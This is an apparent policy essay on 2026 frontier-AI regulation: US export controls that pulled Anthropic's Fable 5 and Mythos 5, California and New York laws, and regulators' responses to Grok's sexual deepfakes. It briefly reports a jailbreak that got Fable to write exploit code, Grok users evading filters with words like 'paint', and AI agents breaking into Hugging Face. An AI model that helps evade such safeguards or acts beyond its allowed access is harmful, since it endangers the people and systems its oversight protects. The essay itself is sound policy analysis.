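Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations working on cyber defence could use it.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The restriction applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

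Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

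Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks, and all of them could write the exploit code, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the claim is fairly easy for others to check. The company still trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

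On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Under a second letter, on 30 June, a licence was "no longer required" for either model, Cyber Security News (2026) reported. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

Anthropic also committed to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power and staff for government testing. Several of these commitments resemble what the EU asks of providers of models with systemic risk. The EU can fine a provider that breaks its duties, whereas Anthropic's commitments carry no penalty, though it could receive another letter.

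### Is using a chatbot an export?

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. The act applies to technology in general, so the department did not need an AI statute. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Congress also exempted most decisions under the act from the usual rules for court review of agency decisions.

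BIS had often used such letters to block sales of chip technology to China. But the breadth of this order was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)). Ordinary licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

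The main legal doubt concerns the word "release". Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chatbot user receives no technology in this sense, because the user gets answers but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

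Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic had itself warned that Chinese laboratories were doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to the copying of ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed export rules exclude that version. If sharing a program doesn't count as a release just because someone could laboriously copy it, it is hard to see why giving access to a chatbot should.

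The letter was also oddly broad. One of the rules it cited covers military intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but Commerce restricted every foreign national, including those from allied countries.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was somewhat more sympathetic and called the legal authority plausible. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack could fit that definition. That would support controls on dangerous answers, but to justify cutting off all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work. Rozenshtein also pointed out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover such access.

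The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before a court could settle the question.

A Just Security analysis of the June order had argued that courts would quickly stop any permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute. That is probably right, but in this case a plausible basis was enough for the government to impose a restriction. A new model may be a company's best for only a few months, so a restriction can have most of its effect before a judge rules on it.

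The export law also has a purpose clause, in which Congress declared that the government should use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the American economy, and only as far as necessary for aims such as national security. Commerce never had to explain publicly how it weighed those effects before removing a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

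### GPT-5.6 and the seven-page framework

On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. It gave them only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government, and said officials had asked for this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. The administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

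In mid-July CNBC reported that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

The voluntary framework that the June order called for was ready by early August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that officials planned to exempt lower-cost "open" models, which developers publish for others to download. The administration has not published the framework, and Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued on 1 September to obtain it. The group also wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the framework has (Allen,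 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the list of withheld records includes a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", which may contain the rules for releasing the most powerful American models.

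The administration also has a nonbinding accord with the frontier laboratories. On 3 December the chairs of its AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's central goals. One goal is to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). If companies meet that deadline, the United States will have obtained outside audits without a law requiring them.

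### Why Anthropic, and why then?

The administration's defenders describe the directive as a narrow national-security exception to a promotional policy that still stands. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused the government's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The restriction was brief, and BIS has not become stricter in general. By July it had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

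The weak point in this defence is that other public models could apparently do the same thing. Removing only Fable would have protected very little, unless officials knew of something worse than Anthropic had seen.

Critics suspected that a quarrel with Anthropic was behind the export directive. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" during a dispute over military use of its models, and Anthropic was fighting that decision in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. These facts make it more plausible that officials gave Anthropic less benefit of the doubt than they would have given a friendlier company.

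But OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration and still had to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which is the main reason to think the quarrel doesn't explain everything.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a "de facto licensing system". After seeing what had happened to a competitor, OpenAI asked for approval, waited and received it. Kessler made this connection when he told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the administration had created the worst kind of licensing, because it had no agreed thresholds and acted after the model was already in use.

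I think the US government's treatment of frontier models in the summer of 2026 is best described as de facto licensing. Bad relations probably explain why it threatened Anthropic but made a request to OpenAI. The term implies more order than there was, since applicants for an ordinary licence can read the criteria and usually appeal against a refusal. The evidence also comes from only two companies within a month. If a developer released a covered model against the government's wishes and nothing happened, the case for calling this licensing would be much weaker.

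### California and New York

The federal government has also tried to limit the states' role. Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), aimed to replace differing state rules with a light national policy. The Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. However, a president cannot repeal a state law by order, and two large states have passed laws on frontier AI.

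California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its findings cover the state's lead in AI innovation and the benefits of AI before catastrophic risks. The law also starts work on a public computing cluster for researchers. Like the Korean act, it combines support for the industry with duties on the largest developers.

California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. South Korea uses the same threshold but adds two conditions that California doesn't. Developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the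 state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law therefore applies before a model's release, when the EU's powers are in doubt. It also protects employees who report dangers.

Each developer writes its own plan instead of meeting a safety standard set by the law, and breaks the law by ignoring the plan or making false statements about risk. A modest plan is therefore easier to comply with than an ambitious one. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That cap is about 50 times the Korean maximum but, for a company with a turnover of $50 billion, only about 1/1,500 of the EU maximum for model providers.

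New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) began as a stricter bill. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's SB 53. They dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The remaining duties resemble SB 53's, except that developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

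| | **SB 53** | **RAISE Act** | **Federal export controls** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated aim** | Transparency, with support for innovation | Responsible AI, safety and education | National security, with regard for the economy |
| **Main duty** | Publish a safety plan, follow it, report incidents | Much the same, with faster reporting | Get a licence when Commerce requires one |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Criminal: $1 million per violation, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals |
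| **Can it stop a release?** | No | No | Yes |
| **Use against frontier models** | In force since January 2026 | None possible before 1 January 2027 | Two models withdrawn for 18 days |

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, in the state's best-known action against a frontier developer. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

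SB 53 is an awkward basis for that allegation because it imposes no general duty to have adequate safeguards. The state could use it if OpenAI broke its published plan or made false statements about risk. SB 53 may not even have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Under the law, a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer is reportable only in some circumstances outside tests designed to provoke deception.

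California's older law fits the allegation better. The Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, so the state can bring a civil case over a breach of another statute, such as its computer crime law. The penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, but a judge can also order a company to change how it works. The state can also sue over a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a community.

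If a court accepted such a claim, California law would impose a duty on developers that the legislature left out of SB 53. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. The case could therefore make developers test more carefully than SB 53 does, though it would probably take years.

### Powers kept outside the AI law

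A company lawyer who read only the June order would have expected cooperation and no licences, but the government used export regulations to remove Fable. Similarly, most of the large fines on Korean telecoms companies came from statutes other than the Network Act. Europe had a similar case in 2023, before the AI Act existed, when Italy's data protection authority objected to how ChatGPT handled personal data and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks.

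A government with powers like these gives up little by promising light regulation, which is why the administration could disclaim licensing in the June order. The order's purpose clause may still have been sincere, since officials probably did want fast releases and lifted the controls within three weeks.

Such powers are not available for every purpose. The FCC, for example, repeatedly lost in court when it relied on older laws to support its net neutrality rules. The export law gave the Commerce Department a better starting point because it already covered intangible technology and let officials act before they had to defend their decisions.

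The two models disappeared from Europe, Japan and South Korea because their developer is American. Japan also controls technology exports, but it could not have used those controls to switch off an American model at its source. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation that depends on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". An American export official can protect users in Tokyo from a dangerous model, but can also take away a safe one they rely on without owing them an explanation.

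An export letter can stop a model from reaching foreigners, but it doesn't require the developer to report incidents or explain its tests, so it is of limited use for supervision. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has collected written answers about security and training data from companies whose sales it has never blocked. Anthropic had let US officials test Fable's safeguards before its launch, but it did so voluntarily.

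Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a transparent and fair process. Rozenshtein and the Center for American Progress also want Congress to write the rules. A statute would give companies criteria to meet and a court to appeal to. It would also require Congress to decide openly whether to license frontier models, a decision the June order let the administration avoid.

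## Are people safer under one kind of law than the other?

Fines and information requests show what regulators did, but people may be no safer afterwards. The fairest way to compare safety under different laws is to find a product that failed under all of them at the same time. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, did so in the winter of 2025–26, when users got it to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Governments with very different AI laws all had to respond within a few weeks.

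### How Grok failed

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), xAI added an image generator to its chatbot Grok in August 2024. By the following spring, users could tell the @Grok account on X to edit a picture, and the result appeared in public. A new model in July 2025 kept people's faces more recognisable. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those other people had posted. Users got around the filters with innocent words such as "paint" and "floss".

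The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that showed children. Another estimate for the same period was 1.8 million in total.

xAI changed Grok in stages. The Star's *Factbox-Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI photos* (2026) reports a promise on 2 January to fix the safeguards and, on 8 January, a limit on image-making to paying subscribers. That limit left other routes open, including the new button.

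On 14 January the companies announced two further changes. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, the @Grok account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. xAI also stopped users from generating images of people in such clothing in places "where it's illegal", but did not name them. The Jakarta Post's *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) reports that Reuters could get sexualised images from the chatbot in private until that day. By the next day this seemed to have stopped in at least some countries.

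The group AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December and found that over half contained people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January the share in its sample was close to 10%. Most of that fall came too early for the 14 January announcement to have had much effect, so the subscriber limit or the bad publicity probably contributed more. The share is a crude measure because it doesn't show who had consented or how many images Grok made in total.

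A Reuters test cited in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform.

### Which laws governments used

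*Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) records most of the early responses. All dates in the table are from 2026.

| Place | First action | Main law | Power used | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | 9 January | AI promotion act | Request to improve, with a warning of formal guidance | No known outcome |
| **South Korea** | 14 January | Network Act | Demand for a youth-protection plan | No known outcome |
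| **EU** | 8 January | Digital Services Act | Order to keep documents, then a formal investigation | Undecided |
| **UK** | 5 January | Online Safety Act | Demand for an explanation, then a formal investigation | Undecided |
| **California** | 14 January | State laws on sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | Investigation, then a cease-and-desist letter | No known outcome |
| **Indonesia** | 10 January | Anti-pornography laws | Block on Grok | Lifted 1 February |
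| **Malaysia** | 11 January | Communications act of 1998 | Block on Grok | Lifted 23 January |
| **Philippines** | 16 January | Child pornography and cybercrime acts | Block on Grok | Lifted 21 January |

Japan was the only one of these to rely on a general AI law, and its law is the weakest. The Cabinet Office asked X to improve Grok, and a week later the company had not replied, according to *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (Kaneko, 2026). Bernama reported that the government might issue guidance under the AI law if nothing changed. X had announced its restrictions two days before the minister complained that it had not replied, so Japan may have got some of what it wanted anyway. In July, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications sent X a formal recommendation under the country's platform law, but it concerned information that X had failed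 to publish.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect eight days after the country's media regulator made its demand of X. According to The Korea Times' *Korea moves to investigate Grok over sexually exploitative deepfake images* (2026), the regulator gave X two weeks to respond and could fine it up to KRW 10 million (about $6,900) for ignoring the request. The privacy regulator began a separate preliminary review. The AI act would have added little even without its grace period, because its main rule on deepfakes is that companies must label them, and a label doesn't stop a woman's colleagues from passing the picture around.

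The EU could not use its AI Act either, because neither the Commission's powers over models nor the ban on systems that make such images had taken effect. The Commission instead opened an investigation under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 26 January, according to Bellissens (2026) in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act* lists the duties at issue, which include sending the Commission a special risk report on Grok's features in X.

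Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She doubts that a new ban was the best response when the EU had not enforced its existing rules, and notes heavy pressure from the US administration to relax the DSA. Her argument is persuasive for X, but the DSA's strictest duties cover only very large platforms, and many undressing apps are tiny.

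Britain has no general AI law. Its communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January and can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It can also ask a court to block a site. British law treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other post but does not cover some chatbots that talk to one user at a time, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*. On 3 February, Ofcom decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this case (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The same day, the privacy regulator, the ICO, opened investigations into both X and xAI (ICO, 2026).

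In October Ofcom dropped the part of its case about children seeing pornography, after X fixed a fault, unrelated to Grok, that let unverified accounts past its age checks. Ofcom still has not issued a provisional finding on the images that prompted the case.

California's SB 53 had been in force for two weeks, but it deals with catastrophic risk. The attorney general instead ordered xAI to stop creating and publishing the images, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General issued cease and desist letter to xAI* (2026). French prosecutors used criminal law and searched X's Paris offices in February.

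### Who was better protected?

Only three of the places in the table blocked Grok, and they used laws that were at least ten years old. The blocks lasted between five days and about three weeks. Indonesia lifted its block after X promised stronger safeguards, but threatened to restore it if X broke the promise, according to Digital Watch's *Grok faces regulatory scrutiny in South Korea over explicit AI content*.

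A block stops people in Indonesia from using Grok, but someone in Texas can still upload a photo of an Indonesian woman. The restriction "where it's illegal" has the same limit because it depends on where the user is, so a woman in Seoul relies partly on the law of whatever country her harasser lives in. A country's rules on image-making therefore protect foreigners about as much as they protect its citizens.

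Nobody can say which government made xAI act. The limit to subscribers came on the day the Commission ordered X to keep its documents. The restrictions of 14 January came on the day California opened its investigation and South Korea made its demand. Two blocks and the British case also fell within four days of those restrictions. American senators had also asked Apple and Google to enforce their app store rules against X and Grok. I think the combined pressure mattered more than any single law, but that is a guess, because xAI might have made the same changes to protect its advertising business.

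The authority that reached a decision soonest had the weakest powers. Canada's privacy commissioner opened a case on 15 January and published findings on 11 June. He concluded that X and xAI had broken the law by using people's images without valid consent, and had not shown that their new safeguards worked. The companies disagreed, and the commissioner could not force them to comply. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that he called for stronger powers. The EU and Britain can impose very large fines, but after eleven months neither had decided whether X had done anything wrong. Some of this delay results from those powers, since a company facing a fine of billions has a right to see the evidence and reply.

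Britain and the United States also protect victims of sexual deepfakes with a stricter rule than the EU's. Both now require platforms to remove the deepfakes within 48 hours, whereas EU law sets no fixed deadline (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, *Targeted and Ignored*, 2026).

### Rare accidents

The harm from Grok's images was unusually easy to compare across legal systems, because there were millions of images and anyone could see them. The harms that worry people most about frontier models, such as an attack on a power grid, have been rare or have not happened. The July 2026 break-ins by AI agents were serious, but a handful of incidents is too few to show which legal system keeps people safer.

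Suppose a strict law halves the rate of serious AI accidents, from an average of one every five years to one every ten. Over ten years, a country with the lenient law would expect two accidents and a country with the strict law would expect one. If accidents are independent, the strict country would have fewer accidents in only about 61% of such decades. The two would tie in about 21%, and the strict country would have more in about 18%, so comparing accident counts over a single decade would make the strict law look useless or harmful nearly 40% of the time.

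### Rules that act at a distance

Most frontier developers are American, so other governments reach them through local subsidiaries, users or sales. Before it could investigate, Canada's privacy office had to establish a "real and substantial connection" to the country, which it did partly by citing xAI's 1.3 million daily users there. Ofcom could investigate X but not the company that built the model.

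A developer can also apply one government's rule to everyone, as X did with the @Grok account. Suppose an EU demand makes a developer cut the share of dangerous requests that its model answers from 10% to 5%, and the developer releases that version worldwide. Researchers testing the model in Paris and Tokyo would measure 5% in both cities and might conclude that EU law had made no difference. The better a strict law works, the more it can help people in lenient countries, so comparing countries tends to understate its effect.

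Some developers do the opposite and restrict a feature only where they must. Comparing countries then works much better, but outsiders have to know where the restrictions apply, and xAI never published its list of those places.

### How reporting makes a country look dangerous

By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts with child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images that users in Canada had reported. Canada has about 0.5% of the world's population, and 0.5% of 3 million images is about 15,000. The two figures use different definitions, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. xAI could not give a figure for its separate Grok app because it had no reliable way of counting.

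Irish police had 244 investigations into Grok images by 3 March, in a country with less than a seventh of Canada's population. The Irish figure is 15 times Canada's per person, but Grok is very unlikely to have been 15 times as dangerous in Ireland. The Irish figure counts police cases, while the Canadian figure counts posts that a company agreed to delete.

The choice of unit matters just as much in international databases. One entry in an OECD incident monitor, *Grok AI Blocked and Restricted After Generating Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), covers blocks in two countries and official scrutiny in three others. The same events could count as one incident, five or 3 million.

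Mandatory reporting also biases comparisons, because it can make the safer country look more dangerous. Suppose two countries have the same number of AI users and would have the same number of serious incidents without regulation. In one, companies voluntarily report 4% of serious incidents. In the other, a strict law reduces incidents by 40% and makes companies report 80% of the rest. The second country would record 12 times as many incidents despite having 40% fewer.

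| | Voluntary reporting | Mandatory reporting |
|---|---|---|
| **Incidents that happened** | 100 | 60 |
| **Incidents that companies reported** | 4 | 48 |
| **Incidents that outside researchers found** | 25 | 15 |
| **Incidents on both lists** | 1 | 12 |

On the official figures, the country with the strict law looks 12 times as dangerous, although it is much safer. The second list can correct this. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many turn up in a second catch. The same method gives

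total ≈ (reported incidents × researchers' incidents) / incidents on both lists.

The estimate is 60 for the strict country (48 × 15 / 12) and 100 for the lenient country (4 × 25 / 1). The second estimate is fragile. If the researchers had found two of the four reported incidents instead of one, it would have been 50, and the lenient country would have looked safer. The method also assumes that the lists are independent, but famous incidents tend to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low.

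### What studies could have measured by now

As of December 2026, there was very little evidence with which to study whether AI laws had made developers safer. The EU's powers over models were four months old, South Korea had suspended most enforcement, and New York's law had not taken effect. Japan's act has no penalties to study. California's SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, but it applies to all the largest developers that do business in the state, which leaves few similar companies to compare them with.

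The evidence on delayed releases is better. China's check before release delays public chatbots by design, and the American export order kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for 18 days. Neither case shows that the delay prevented any harm. The enforcement record so far doesn't separate the effect of AI laws on developers' safety practices and the number of incidents from the effects of bad publicity, customers' demands and older laws.

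The audit by Shultz and colleagues comes closest to a usable measure of outcomes, although it covers only sexual deepfakes and does not compare legal systems. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found some link to deepfake pornography for 50 members, 46 of them women (about one in six female members). But only eight members, all women (about 3% of female members), had manipulated sexual images online at the time. Another 22 appeared on pages that put their biography or portrait next to a link to an undressing app, and some of the other results were leftover search entries for sites that had closed.

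The audit does not depend on reports from victims or companies. It came out two months before the EU's ban on such systems began, so it can serve as a baseline. If researchers repeat it in late 2027 and run the same search for British and Japanese legislators, they could see whether exposure falls faster for Europeans. But because the websites are often offshore and open to users everywhere, an effective ban might lower the numbers for all three groups.

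### Data that would settle the question

The most useful data would come from running the same test on the same product in different countries every few months, using local accounts. Ofcom did something similar for Grok in one country, using its own accounts and devices in a behavioural audit planned for February and March. Such image tests need photographs of consenting adults, and nobody can lawfully test for child abuse images this way.

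Testing how a model responds in different countries takes far less time than waiting for accidents. If Grok complied with 10% of forbidden requests in one country and 5% in another, about 430 requests in each would detect the difference four times out of five. For frontier models, testers could try known jailbreaks instead and record how often the model helps with a cyberattack.

Testing alone would still miss the effect of a rule that a developer applies worldwide. To measure that effect, researchers would need results from before and after each law's start date. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and South Korea's grace period could end later that month. In August 2027, the EU's rules begin to apply to models that were already on sale before August 2025. If dangerous answers fell right after one of these dates, and only among the affected developers, that would be fairly strong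 evidence that the law was responsible. But there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, so one company's change of policy could produce the same pattern by chance.

Researchers would also need information from inside the companies. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. If regulators collected such staffing figures every year, along with the tests each company ran and the releases it postponed, they could check whether companies' practices had changed without waiting for accidents. Incident reports would have to use the same definition in every country and include the number of users, so that a large country would not look worse just because it had more users.

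Regulators already have some of this information. The EU's AI Office has developers' written answers about security, and California receives summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Pooling this information would be difficult. Tech Policy Press' *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* reports that even online safety regulators in the same network work under different laws, which limit what they can tell each other.
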